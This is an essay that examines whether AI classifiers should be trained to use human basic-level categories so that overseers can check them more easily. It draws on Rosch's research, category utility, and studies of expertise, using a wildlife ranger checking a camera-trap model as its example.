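# Human category levels and the oversight of AI models

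## The question and the argument for human-level categories

People can name the same thing at several levels of detail. A collie is also a dog, a mammal and an animal, but most people who see one call it a dog. AI models that recognize things also sort them into categories, but not necessarily at the level people favor. Both the psychology of categories and AI safety bear on whether developers should train models to use that level so that people can check the models more easily.

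Suppose a model sorts wildlife photographs from a nature reserve into 4,000 types, and a ranger checks its work. The ranger uses broad categories such as "deer", "fox" and "bird", while the model has dozens of types for deer alone, split by species, sex, age and coat. If the model labels a fox as a deer, the ranger will see the mistake at a glance. But if it labels a young doe as the wrong species of deer, the ranger will probably miss the mistake and may not even know to look for it. Coarser labels would avoid this problem, but they would also lose the detail needed for tasks such as counting fawns.

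Models of roughly this kind are in daily use. Large conservation projects run camera traps, which passing animals set off, and collect more pictures than their staff can look at. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) describes Google's SpeciesNet, which sorts such pictures into 2,498 categories. In Google's tests, it named the species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct. For every thousand animals, that comes to about 46 wrong species names, plus 170 animals not identified to the species. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game uses SpeciesNet for a first pass, and people then verify the results.

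Developers of these tools have chosen very different levels of detail. MegaDetector, which many projects use to find the animals in their pictures, returns only "animal", "person" or "vehicle". Google's software page for SpeciesNet lists labels for species alongside much broader ones, such as "felidae" (the cat family) and "mammalia". In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) attribute MegaDetector's ability to work almost anywhere in the world to its coarse labels. But they see the single class for all birds in DeepFaune, a European model, as a weakness, because British surveys need the species. Their own model sometimes divides a species further, with separate classes for capercaillie cocks and hens. So some tools already use levels other than the ranger's, and some of the people who use them want a finer one.

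### Levels, granularity and oversight

The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defined a category as a number of objects that people consider equivalent. A taxonomy is a system that relates categories by inclusion. Each category except the broadest lies entirely within one broader category. The more a category includes, the higher its level.

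The basic level is the middle level of a taxonomy ("dog", "chair"), which most people use first and fastest when naming things, as Rosch's experiments first indicated. Above it are superordinate categories such as "animal" and "furniture", and below it are subordinate ones such as "beagle" and "kitchen chair". In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch explained the preference for the middle level as a trade-off. Finer categories let a person predict more about a thing from its name, but they take more mental effort, and it is useless to separate things whose differences don't matter for the purpose at hand.

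Everyday category levels do not match zoological ranks. The ranger uses "deer" and "bird" at the same level, but deer are a family and birds are a class of about ten thousand species. A developer therefore could not give the model the ranger's level by choosing a single zoological rank.

Granularity is how finely a set of categories divides its domain. The model's 4,000 types are finer than the ranger's three words, but that alone may do little harm. If every type lies wholly inside "deer", "fox" or "bird", a lookup table can translate the model's labels into the ranger's. A difference in boundaries is harder to fix. If one type covers all large animals at dusk, including both deer and wild boar, no table can translate it, because only some of its members are deer.

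Oversight means people, called overseers, checking what a model does, outputs or computes, and correcting it where needed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in operation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) draws several requirements from the article, including that overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026. The high-risk rules may not cover the ranger's photographs, but the same difficulty arises there, because a person can hardly interpret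 an output correctly without knowing what its categories cover.

### Three places to look for a model's categories

A model's categories can show up in the words it puts out, in its internal representation, and in the distinctions that drive its decisions.

The words are the easiest to inspect. SpeciesNet picks its labels from a fixed list, while a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can use any words in a language. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer.

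Those lists of numbers, and the ones each layer of the model computes from them, make up the representation of the picture. Similar inputs have similar numbers, so a representation can group things the model has no word for. Researchers often examine representations with a probe, a small classifier they train to recover a property such as "has hooves" from the numbers alone.

A distinction drives a model's decisions if it makes a difference to the output. For example, if adding antlers to the animal in a picture or changing the grass behind it changes the label, the decision depends on that feature. To find these distinctions, researchers have to change the picture or the numbers inside the model and see whether the label changes.

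A model's written answers can reflect different categories from its internal representations. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this gap in *VLMs Need Words*. They marked a point on an object in one photograph and asked vision-language models which of four points in a second photograph matched it. Some points had ordinary names, such as the pedal of a bicycle, and others had none, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. The researchers also bypassed the written answer and picked the candidate whose internal representation was most similar to that of the reference point. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for the largest version they tested of Qwen3VL, an open model. Its last row comes from a version of the task that used computer-drawn squiggles instead of photographed objects.

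| What the model had to match | Best written answers | Internal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Points with a name | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Points without a name | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Squiggles without a name | 57.1 | 86.1 |

The internal scores come from whichever layer did best, which inflates them somewhat. Within the Qwen3VL family, the larger models also had smaller gaps for things without names. Still, the models' internal representations held distinctions that their written answers missed, mostly where no word existed. The answers improved when the researchers taught models arbitrary names for the squiggles.

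The information a probe can read from a model can also differ from the information the model uses to decide. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision model to count black shapes on a grid. They ran it on a picture with two shapes, copied the internal numbers for one of them, and pasted these into the same position while the model processed a picture with only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although a probe recovered the count only poorly from those numbers. In the last layers, a probe recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but pasting the numbers did not change the answer. An overseer reading the last layers would therefore have easily found the count where it no longer affected the answer. This was one small model on an artificial task, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the mismatch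 preliminary, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns more generally that later layers may never use the property that a probe detects.

A model can give the right label on the wrong evidence. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 models could tell individual jaguars apart, which should be done by coat pattern. They gave each model the jaguar without its surroundings, and then the surroundings with the jaguar painted out. Three of the models, none of them further trained for this task, matched jaguars better from the surroundings than from the animal. Models that name species have the same weakness. Fergus and colleagues recount earlier work showing that a model can associate a species with the vegetation and lighting at particular camera stations, and then do worse at new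 ones. In the ranger's reserve, such a model might label a roe deer correctly because of the clearing it stands in. The ranger would see a correct label at a familiar level of detail and have no reason to object.

A proposal to give models human-level categories has to specify whether they belong in the model's output labels or in its internal representation. Merging 4,000 labels into "deer", "fox" and "bird" is quick but doesn't change the representation. Training a model until its representation groups animals as people do takes much more work and may still fall short. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) caution in *Concept Alignment* that a human-like arrangement of a model's representations does not guarantee that the model uses human concepts in a human-like way.

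### The six premises

To conclude that developers should train models at the human level, one needs all of the following.

1. People have a stable preferred level. A developer needs a target that stays much the same from person to person and from task to task. Evidence that the level moves with knowledge, culture or purpose would count against this, since the ranger and a deer biologist might then need different models.

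2. An overseer loses something when the model's categories differ from the overseer's own. The loss could be in mistakes that go unnoticed, in time, or in misplaced trust. The premise would be in trouble if overseers did just as well with unfamiliar categories as with familiar ones.

3. Models do not already share the human level. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the broader assumption that people and machines have different concepts, and say openly that they take it as a premise. If models without any special training turned out to name and group things at the basic level, there would be nothing to fix.

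4. Training can give models the human level at a tolerable cost. Part of the cost is computing and human labeling, and part is whatever the model can no longer do afterwards. A model that lost distinctions its users need, or that changed its words and nothing else, would be evidence against the premise.

5. A model so trained is easier to oversee. This does not follow from premise 2, because training might remove the mismatch in categories and leave the overseer's difficulty where it was, as with the roe deer in its clearing. A trial in which overseers caught no more errors after the training than before it would tell against the premise.

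6. No cheaper remedy exists. The rivals include a lookup table, lessons for the ranger in the model's types, and the new words that Hewitt and colleagues want people and machines to share. The premise fails if any of these brings the same benefit for less.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

People who favor human-level categories may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that people cannot properly oversee a model unless it shares the basic level. The weak claim is that sharing the basic level helps oversight.

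One clear counterexample would refute the strong claim. If the ranger can check the 4,000 types well enough with a field guide and a lookup table, a shared level was not necessary. Rane and colleagues come close to the strong claim when they argue that concept alignment, meaning that people and AI systems understand the world through the same concepts, has to come before any attempt to align values. But their thesis is about concepts in general, and two parties can share a level without sharing a concept. In one of their examples, a young child and an adult watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and the child believes that the tall glass holds more. Both can talk about "glass" and "juice" at the same level of detail, but the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

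The weak claim is more plausible and harder to refute, because it is a matter of degree. But it can be true even if the case for training fails. If human-level categories help the ranger a little, and a lookup table helps as much with almost no effort, then premise 6 is false and there is no reason to train for those categories. Testing the weak claim means comparing overseers who work with the two kinds of model, for instance by counting how many of the model's mistakes each group catches in an hour.

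## What the basic level is and how it is measured

If people have a stable preferred level, as the first premise holds, we should be able to find it in more than one way. The names people use are one kind of evidence, but they might only reflect the habits of English speakers. Rosch and colleagues (1976) therefore studied the things themselves as well as their names, in twelve experiments. The first four examined at what level things begin to have a lot in common, and the other eight examined whether people recognize, name and learn things at that same level.

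### What the members of a category share

For the first experiment, the researchers chose nine taxonomies from everyday English, among them furniture, tools and birds. Each contained one broad name, three middle ones and six narrow ones, for a total of 90 names. For example, "furniture" included "table", "lamp" and "chair", and "chair" included "kitchen chair" and "living room chair". Two hundred students each listed every attribute they could think of for nine of the names. Twenty students worked on each name, and the researchers kept an attribute if at least six of them had listed it. Seven judges then reviewed the lists, and the researchers added or removed an attribute only when all seven agreed. The table shows the average number of attributes that remained for the middle and the narrow names.

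| Taxonomy | Broad name | Middle names | Narrow names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

In the first six rows, the count rises sharply from the broad name to the middle ones, and in most of them it then levels off. The lists contained no attributes for furniture in general, but for chairs they included legs, a seat, a back and holding people. "Kitchen chair" added nothing, and "living room chair" added only "large", "soft" and "cushion". Vehicles are a partial exception, since narrow names such as "sports car" and "city bus" added about five attributes on average. Many of the attributes added at the middle level are parts, such as the seat and back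 of a chair. Tversky and Hemenway (1991) argue that common basic categories generally have characteristic parts.

The students might only have been listing what they associated with a word. To check this, two more people listed attributes while looking at 20 real or pictured examples of each of nine kinds of thing. Their lists included every attribute on the judges' lists and, on average, only one more per kind.

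The same jump appeared in how people use things. Another 200 students described, step by step, the body movements they make when using an object. Their descriptions had one movement in common for furniture as a whole, an average of 11.7 for middle-level kinds such as chairs, and 12.3 for narrower kinds. People sit down on almost any chair in the same way, but the way they use furniture varies from one kind to another.

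Both of these tests relied on what people wrote, so the researchers also compared shapes. They traced the outlines of photographed objects, scaled them to the same size, laid one over another and measured how much they overlapped. For 15 of 16 kinds, such as shirts, cars and dogs, members of the kind overlapped more with each other than with other members of the broader category. Dividing the kinds further increased the overlap, but by much less. In a related test, students saw drawings that averaged two outlines. When both outlines came from the same kind, the students named it correctly 78% of the time. When the outlines came from different kinds within a broad category, such as clothing, students who recognized neither object did no better than chance at guessing even the broad category.

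### Naming and recognizing things

When students named pictures freely, 1,595 of their 1,618 names were at the basic level, 14 were narrower and one was broader. Some students had all 54 pictures in front of them and still wrote "car", even though that name did not distinguish the sports car from the sedan. The students mostly knew the other names when asked. They were not simply using the most common words either, because in nine of 15 comparisons the broader word was more frequent in written English.

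To measure speed, the researchers had 45 students hear a name and then, half a second later, see a photograph. The students pressed one key if the name fitted the photograph and another if it did not. When the name fitted, they took an average of 535 milliseconds to respond for basic-level names, 591 for broader ones and 659 for narrower ones.

This test resembles the job of the ranger, who reads a model's label and judges whether it fits the picture. But Rosch's wrong names always came from a different broad category, so a student shown a chair might have heard "apple" but never "table". This made the wrong names much easier to reject than a model's mistakes are likely to be.

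Children seem to group things at the basic level before they know all the names for those groups. In one study, three-year-olds saw three pictures and were asked which two were the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when two of the pictures shared a basic category, such as two cats shown with a car, but only 55% of the time when the two shared just a broader category, such as a car and a train. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. When asked why the two basic-level pictures belonged together, the children gave the correct name only 65% of the time.

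### Trees, fish and birds

In the last three rows of the table, the students' basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird", one step broader than Rosch and colleagues expected. The anthropologist Brent Berlin had found evidence that the earliest plant names in a language refer to groups like oak and maple, so they had placed "oak", "trout" and "sparrow" in the middle of their taxonomies, with "tree", "fish" and "bird" as the broad names. But the students already listed 14 attributes for birds in general, and narrowing the category to sparrows, eagles or cardinals added only two. The body movements showed the same pattern.

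The researchers revised their classification to match, so the naming figures count "bird" as a basic-level name and are weaker as independent evidence for living things. The speed test provides no evidence on this point because it left out trees, fish and birds. This was partly because students often could not identify them any more narrowly. In a later conference poster, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, Rogers, Watling and colleagues found that healthy volunteers were fastest and most accurate at the middle level in a test with names such as "animal", "bird" and "kingfisher".

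Rosch and colleagues suspected that both levels were available in nature but that their city-dwelling students did not know enough about trees to use the lower one. A hint of this came from one participant, a former airplane mechanic, who listed far more attributes for airplanes than anyone else. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later followed up on this observation in *Object Categories and Expertise*. Differences in knowledge might also explain why English speakers, like the ranger with "deer" and "bird", usually name mammals one level lower than other animals.

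### Cue validity and category utility

Rosch and colleagues proposed predicting the basic level by scoring each category on cue validity. The validity of a cue, such as wings, for a category, such as birds, is the probability that a thing with the cue belongs to the category, or P(c|f) for category c and feature f. They added up the validities of all of a category's attributes and argued that the total is highest at the basic level, because members of broader categories share few attributes and narrower categories share most of their attributes with their neighbors.

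If cue validity is treated as a probability, it is always at least as high for a more inclusive category. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The same holds for every other feature, so adding up the cue validities does not help. Rosch and colleagues knew this and replied in a footnote that they meant a psychological quantity rather than a true probability. This quantity depends on how many cues a category has and how rarely those cues are misleading. Their reply avoids the problem but doesn't give a definite formula.

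The reverse probability, that of a feature given the category, or P(f|c), has the opposite problem. It tends to favor the narrowest category, because robins vary less than birds do. Another psychologist had suggested multiplying the two probabilities. Corter and Gluck (1992) tried this on three of Rosch's taxonomies in *Explaining Basic Categories*, and the product wrongly favored the broad category in seven of nine cases.

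Corter and Gluck's own measure, category utility, starts from what categories are for. If someone learns that an unseen object is a bird, how much better can they guess its features? Suppose a quarter of all objects have feathers. In experiments on guessing, people tend to match their guesses to the frequencies they have seen, so they would guess "feathers" a quarter of the time. The chance that they guess feathers and the object has them is then ¼ × ¼, or P(f)². Once they know the category, the chance becomes P(f|c)². The gain for one feature is the difference between the two. Adding up the gains for all features, and multiplying by how often an object belongs to the category, gives

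CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

The sum includes features that the category lacks. These lower the score because only correct guesses that a feature is present count, and a person who knows that an object is a bird will no longer make a lucky guess that it has a seat. A feature that everything has adds nothing to the score. In Corter and Gluck's example, learning that a newspaper is a tabloid does not help anyone guess that its ink is black, because all newspapers use black ink.

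A small example shows how the parts of the formula work against each other. It has sixteen objects, made up of eight animals (four birds and four fish) and eight pieces of furniture (four chairs and four tables). Each of these four kinds consists of two pairs, and one pair of birds are robins. A single feature marks all the animals, and none marks furniture as a whole. Each kind has three features that nothing else has, and each pair has one feature of its own. That makes 21 features, and the table shows how much each group of them adds to the sum.

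| | Animal | Bird | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one feature of all animals | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| The twelve features of birds, fish, chairs and tables | 0.750 | 2.250 | 2.250 |
| The eight features of the pairs | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Sum | 1.625 | 3.375 | 3.875 |
| Share of all objects | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Category utility | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

For "bird", for instance, each of the three bird features rises in probability from 1/4 to 1, and together they add 3 × (1 − 1/16), or about 2.81. The nine features of fish, chairs and tables subtract 9 × 1/16, or about 0.56, which leaves 2.250.

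"Robin" has the highest sum, because it allows the best guesses about any one object. But only one object in eight is a robin, so the category seldom helps. Adding a feature that all robins have would also raise the score of "bird", because half of the birds would have it. If every pair gained features at the same rate, "robin" would overtake "bird" only with more than 24 features per pair.

The lead of "bird" over "animal" is much more fragile. A second feature common to all animals would reverse it, with "animal" scoring 1.19 and "bird" 1.03. The middle-level category "chair" scores well above "furniture", which has no feature of its own (0.59 against 0.31).

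Corter and Gluck found the same sensitivity with real data. They used the attribute lists from Rosch's experiment for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, and category utility was highest at the basic level in all nine cases. However, they had calculated it separately within each broad category, where every object is a fruit, for example, and the label "fruit" therefore adds no information. When they added an invented second category that shared no features with the first, the measure was right in only five of nine cases, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When the invented category shared two of the attributes of fruit, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit". The measure therefore predicts the basic level fairly well, but its predictions depend on which other categories are included.

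Category utility predicted the basic level better for categories that experimenters had made up. In one study that Corter and Gluck reanalyzed, people learned names for drawings of fictitious tools at three levels. They verified category membership fastest at the middle level, which also had the highest category utility. Verification took 678 milliseconds there, compared with 723 at the narrow level and 879 at the broad one. In another study they reanalyzed, the psychologists Hoffmann and Ziessler arranged drawings into three hierarchies, with the shared features concentrated at the top, the middle or the bottom, and the basic level shifted accordingly. Category utility was highest at the basic level in two of these hierarchies, and in the third the basic level tied with another level.

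The names of these artificial categories were new to everyone, so neither the length of a word nor its familiarity from childhood can explain the preference. The results also suggest that people prefer the middle level of everyday taxonomies because the most useful features happen to cluster there, not because they have a special liking for the middle.

### Differentiation and the penguin

In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Hiram Brownell proposed a less mathematical explanation, called differentiation. It holds that basic categories are both informative and distinctive. Murphy later explained that a category is informative if knowing that something belongs to it conveys a lot about the thing, and distinctive to the degree that it differs from contrasting categories. "Furniture" is distinctive but conveys little. "Kitchen chair" conveys slightly more than "chair", but kitchen chairs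 are easy to confuse with other chairs.

Differentiation also explains why some things do not follow the rule. A penguin looks so unlike other birds that "penguin" is distinctive as well as informative. Rosch and colleagues predicted in 1976 that people would recognize such atypical members faster by their narrower names. According to *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (Macé, Joubert and colleagues, 2009), later experiments confirmed this, with people categorizing a penguin faster as a penguin than as a bird. Psychologists call the level at which people first recognize a particular thing its entry level. This is the basic level for most things, but it can be lower for atypical ones.

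Category utility handles the penguin case poorly because it multiplies by how common a category is. Penguins are rare in most settings, so "penguin" would need an enormous number of features to outscore "bird". Differentiation handles the case better, but developers could not compute a number from it.

The exception would matter in the ranger's reserve. If a developer merged every bird label into "bird" because of Rosch's averages, the ranger would probably get the right word for a sparrow but the wrong one for an owl or a heron.

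### When the broader category comes first

The speed advantage of the basic level can disappear, and even reverse, when people have very little time. Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people briefly see a photograph and respond only if it contains a certain kind of thing. *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes* describes an early version in which people saw each scene for 20 milliseconds and detected animals with 94% accuracy. Their brain activity differed between scenes with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

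Macé and colleagues used this task to compare levels. Their volunteers, none of them experts on birds or dogs, saw photographs for 26 milliseconds each and released a button as fast as they could when they spotted the target. The target was any animal in some rounds and only birds or only dogs in others. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to respond to a bird or a dog than to an animal, which is the reverse of Rosch's result.

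The reversal depended on the other pictures. When the targets were birds or dogs, half of the pictures to ignore showed other animals, and most errors came from these. When the researchers removed all the other animals, people spotted dogs just as fast as they spotted animals. The gap seems to arise because telling a dog from a cat is harder than telling a dog from a building. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* (Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi, 2025) supports this reading with recordings of brain activity. While people looked for animals in general, the signals for birds and for other animals were indistinguishable. When the same people had to pick out birds, the signals began to differ after about 250 milliseconds.

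Ease of comparison can't fully explain Rosch's result, though. Her wrong names came from unrelated categories, which made the basic-level decisions easy. But under similarly easy conditions, Macé's volunteers were equally fast at the basic and broader levels, whereas Rosch's students were 56 milliseconds faster at the basic level. Macé and colleagues think words make the difference. Rosch's students had to match a picture to a new name on every trial, while their own volunteers looked for the same target throughout a round and had little need for names. If so, the basic-level advantage has more to do with linking things to words than with seeing them, and it would still apply to a ranger who checks written labels.

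Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, found reversals even in a task that used names. Participants with semantic dementia, a progressive disease that erodes knowledge of what words and things mean, categorized pictures more accurately as "animal" than as "bird" or "dog". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people first recognize a thing at the basic level and then work out that it is an animal, since these patients often knew that something was an animal without knowing which kind.

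Healthy people did the same when they had to hurry. According to the poster by Rogers and colleagues, the volunteers first answered at their own pace and then had to answer exactly on the last of four beeps. The researchers timed that beep to match each person's usual speed or to come 250 or 400 milliseconds sooner. As the time grew shorter, the advantage of "bird" over "animal" disappeared and then reversed.

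Rogers and Patterson explain all of these results with one model of how the brain stores knowledge. In it, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and similar things have similar patterns. The patterns for birds form a tight cluster, while those for animals in general are spread over a much wider region. When someone sees a canary, the pattern takes a moment to settle. It enters the animal region first, so the name "animal" starts to activate early. Once it reaches the bird cluster, the activation of "bird" rises much faster, and "bird" is the first name to become strong enough to say aloud. A person who has to answer before that point will do better with "animal".

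"Bird" rises faster because of how people learn names. Learning to call a canary a bird helps with every other bird, since their patterns are alike. Learning to call it a canary causes confusion, because learners tend to apply the name to robins and sparrows too. "Animal" applies to things as different as canaries and cows, so learning it for one helps little with the other. The disease distorts the patterns. A canary's distorted pattern may no longer be close to those of other birds, but it will probably still be within the range of animal patterns.

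The reversals do not prove that this model is right, because a simpler theory can also reproduce the shift towards broader categories. In *Object Categorization*, a response to that paper, Close and Pothos (2012) used a theory in which the best grouping of a set of things is the one that gives the shortest description of their similarities. They generated 50 random sets of twelve items, each of which fell most naturally into six groups, and then shifted the items at random. The best grouping had 4.86 groups on average with small shifts and 3.82 with the largest. In their view, dementia adds noise of this kind to stored knowledge, and haste adds it to perception, because people have time to take in only some of a thing's features. But their theory does not predict how fast people respond, so it cannot replace the account of why "bird" overtakes "animal" within a fraction of a second.

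On either explanation, people can still use coarse categories when information is poor. The time limits in these experiments are far tighter than any a ranger would face, so the basic level remains the better guess for ordinary checking. Dark or blurred photographs might also push the ranger towards broader categories, but these studies did not test that.

### In the world or in the perceiver

Rosch and colleagues argued that the basic level depends on both the world and the people who categorize it. Animals with feathers are more likely to have wings than animals with fur, whatever words people use. But what an animal can perceive depends on its species, and a dog's categories surely involve smells that people never notice. People also differ in what they know. They may overlook a pattern, or exaggerate it by treating what is true of most birds as true of all, but they cannot create a pattern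 where there is none.

The made-up hierarchies are good evidence that the basic level depends partly on the world, because the preferred level changed when the experimenters moved the features. The unexpected result for trees is evidence that it also depends on the perceiver, if Rosch's explanation is correct. Her attribute lists cannot separate the two influences completely, because even the people who examined actual objects wrote down only what they noticed and thought worth mentioning.

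The same is true of category utility, which depends on a list of features and a set of things to compare, neither of which has to come from a person. In 1987 the computer scientist Doug Fisher built a measure based on it into COBWEB, a program that forms its own categories. Which categories score highest in such a program depends on the features it receives. Rosch and colleagues had already written that if the only things in the world were very short Phillips screwdrivers, two slightly different lengths could each be a basic category. They thought this a poor description of human expertise but allowed that it might fit "the classification system of a specialized machine". A model that sorts only pictures of deer is such a machine. Its most useful categories might well be does, stags and fawns, while the ranger, who also has to deal with foxes, birds and cars, still calls them all deer.

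## How expertise, culture and purpose change the preferred level

Rosch's airplane mechanic already gave a reason to doubt the first premise, that people have a stable preferred level. Psychologists have since compared experts with novices, and people from very different cultures with each other. They found that the preferred level varied, though sometimes in ways they had not expected.

### Experts on dogs and birds

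Tanaka and Taylor recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, mostly through local clubs. All had at least ten years of experience, and most had more than twenty. Nobody was an expert on both animals, so each group could serve as novices in the other's specialty. Tanaka and Taylor could also compare the same people inside and outside their specialty, which rules out the possibility that experts are just quicker or more talkative in general.

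In the first test, participants had two minutes to list the characteristics of each thing they were given, such as "animal", "bird" and "robin". A characteristic counted as new only if the person had not already listed it for a broader name, so someone who wrote "has wings" for both "bird" and "robin" got credit for it only at "bird". The dog experts listed about eight new behaviors, parts, colors and sizes for "bird" and about six for the average kind of bird. The bird experts also listed about eight for "bird", but they listed about eight for the average kind as well. Their extra knowledge was almost all about particular kinds of bird, and much of it concerned behavior, such as where a species lives and how it feeds. The dog experts' extra knowledge of breeds was more about parts, colors and sizes.

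In the second test, participants named 86 pictures as quickly as they could. Eight showed common birds and dogs, and the rest showed things like tools and fruit. Experts used subordinate names such as "robin" or "beagle" 57% of the time in their own domain, compared with 21% outside it. Bird experts used subordinate names for 74% of the birds, but dog experts used them for only 40% of the dogs.

Tanaka and Taylor attribute this gap to what the two hobbies involve. Birdwatchers, almost by definition, can tell species apart quickly. Dog experts mostly handle, train, groom and breed dogs of one or two breeds, and only one of the experts in the study had worked directly with the breeds pictured. They knew more about beagles than the birdwatchers did, but their hobby rarely required them to identify one quickly by sight.

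The third test was much like Rosch's speed test, except that participants read the name two and a half seconds before the picture appeared. The table shows how long they took on average, in milliseconds, to confirm a correct name.

| | Subordinate ("robin", "beagle") | Basic ("bird", "dog") | Superordinate ("animal") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts looking at birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts looking at dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
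| Dog experts looking at dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts looking at birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

Outside their specialty, both groups were about 90 milliseconds slower with subordinate names than with basic ones. Within it, one group was about 20 milliseconds slower with subordinate names and the other about 20 milliseconds faster, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

The wrong names in this test were closer than Rosch's to the mistakes a ranger would have to catch. A robin might appear after the word "crow", for example. Bird experts took an average of 704 milliseconds to reject the wrong name for a kind of bird, and dog experts took 955. Across both groups, experts wrongly accepted such names 7% of the time in their own domain and 11% outside it. The researchers chose pairs that looked fairly different, so two similar sparrows would probably have been harder to tell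 apart.

Psychologists use the term "downward shift" for this move by experts towards subordinate categories in the domain they know. *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* (Hagen, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) lists birdwatchers, dog show judges, car enthusiasts and fingerprint specialists among the experts whose narrower recognition researchers have studied. The original result also held up when Shen, Mack and Palmeri repeated the speed test online with 23 bird experts in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* (2014). The experts were fastest at the basic level for dogs, and equally fast at the basic and subordinate levels for birds.

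The word "expert" covers very different skills. Shen and colleagues point out that people who know budgerigars well can recognize individual birds in a cage without knowing much about other birds, and that professional chick sexers can quickly tell male hatchlings from female ones. People also sometimes misjudge their own expertise. Hagen and colleagues had to replace two self-nominated bird experts who did worse than the average novice at telling species apart. A developer who wants to know a group's preferred level would therefore have to test it, because job titles and years of experience give only a rough idea.

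### Whether experts lose the original level

Expertise does not simply move the basic level down. The bird experts in the table confirmed "bird" as fast as any other name and much faster than "animal". If their basic level had just moved down, "bird" would have become a broad name that comes to mind slowly, as "animal" is for everyone else. *Effects of Varying Levels of Expertise on the Basic Level of Categorization* (Johnson and Mervis, 1997) reports six experiments on people's knowledge of songbirds, in which the original basic level never lost its privileged status.

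This result fits with the naming test, in which birdwatchers mostly said "robin", if experts gain a second entry level and keep the first. The differentiation theory explains why they would. An expert knows many features that set robins apart from other birds, so "robin" becomes distinctive as well as informative, much as "penguin" is for everyone. But learning about robins does not make birds any harder to tell from dogs, so the expert can still apply "bird" as quickly as before. Both names come to mind at about the same time, so the expert can choose between them, and a birdwatcher will usually find "robin" more useful.

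Tanaka and Taylor refused to call the subordinate level a second basic level, and preferred to say that it had become more accessible. Rosch had defined the basic level partly as the most inclusive one at which things have similar shapes, and dogs have similar shapes no matter how much someone knows about breeds. Rosch and colleagues, however, had considered that experts might have two or more basic levels. This disagreement is mainly about what "basic" should mean. Either way, experts can work at both levels in the domain they know.

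Brain recordings offer some indirect support for the idea that the first entry level survives. *Beyond concreteness*, a paper on how specific words are, reports that such recordings indicate that basic-level distinctions appear earliest and dominate even when a task requires subordinate categories. But this finding is about recognition in general and provides little evidence about experts in particular. It also fits poorly with the reversals at very short viewing times, where "animal" came before "bird".

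Expertise can be very narrow. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that a collie owner may say "collie" for that breed and "dog" for every other. Rosch and colleagues imagined an antique dealer who treats the styles of eighteenth-century chairs as basic categories but sees ordinary kitchen chairs as anyone else does. So one person's preferred level can vary within a single domain. After years of managing both roe deer and red deer, the ranger might well call each by its species name and still say "bird" for every species of bird.

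More knowledge does not always make categories more distinct. Tanaka and Taylor mention a 1984 study by Murphy and a colleague in which the diagnostic categories of expert clinical psychologists were less distinctive than those of child counselors and students. They suggest that abstract categories may be organized differently from object categories. If so, results about birds and dogs may be a poor guide to how people categorize when they oversee a model's judgments about fraud or mental illness.

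### A week of practice with owls

Studies of hobbyists cannot show that practice causes the downward shift, because people with an eye for detail may be more likely to take up birdwatching. Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg therefore trained novices in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise* (2005). For a week, students practiced with photographs of ten species of owls and ten species of wading birds. Half of them learned the species of each owl but labeled all the herons, egrets and ibises "wading bird". The other half did the reverse. Everyone saw both families equally often. The analysis excluded seven of the 28 students because they failed to learn the first six species.

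At the end, the students saw two photographs in quick succession and judged whether they showed the same species. The table gives their d′ scores, which are zero for guessing and rise as people tell "same" from "different" more reliably. Before the training, the students scored between 1.6 and 1.9 on the practice photographs.

| What the photographs showed | After practice with species names | After practice with the family name only |
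|---|---|---|
| The practice photographs | 4.13 | 2.21 |
| New photographs of the same wading birds | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| New photographs of the same owls | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| Unfamiliar species of wading birds | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Unfamiliar species of owls | 1.90 | 1.67 |

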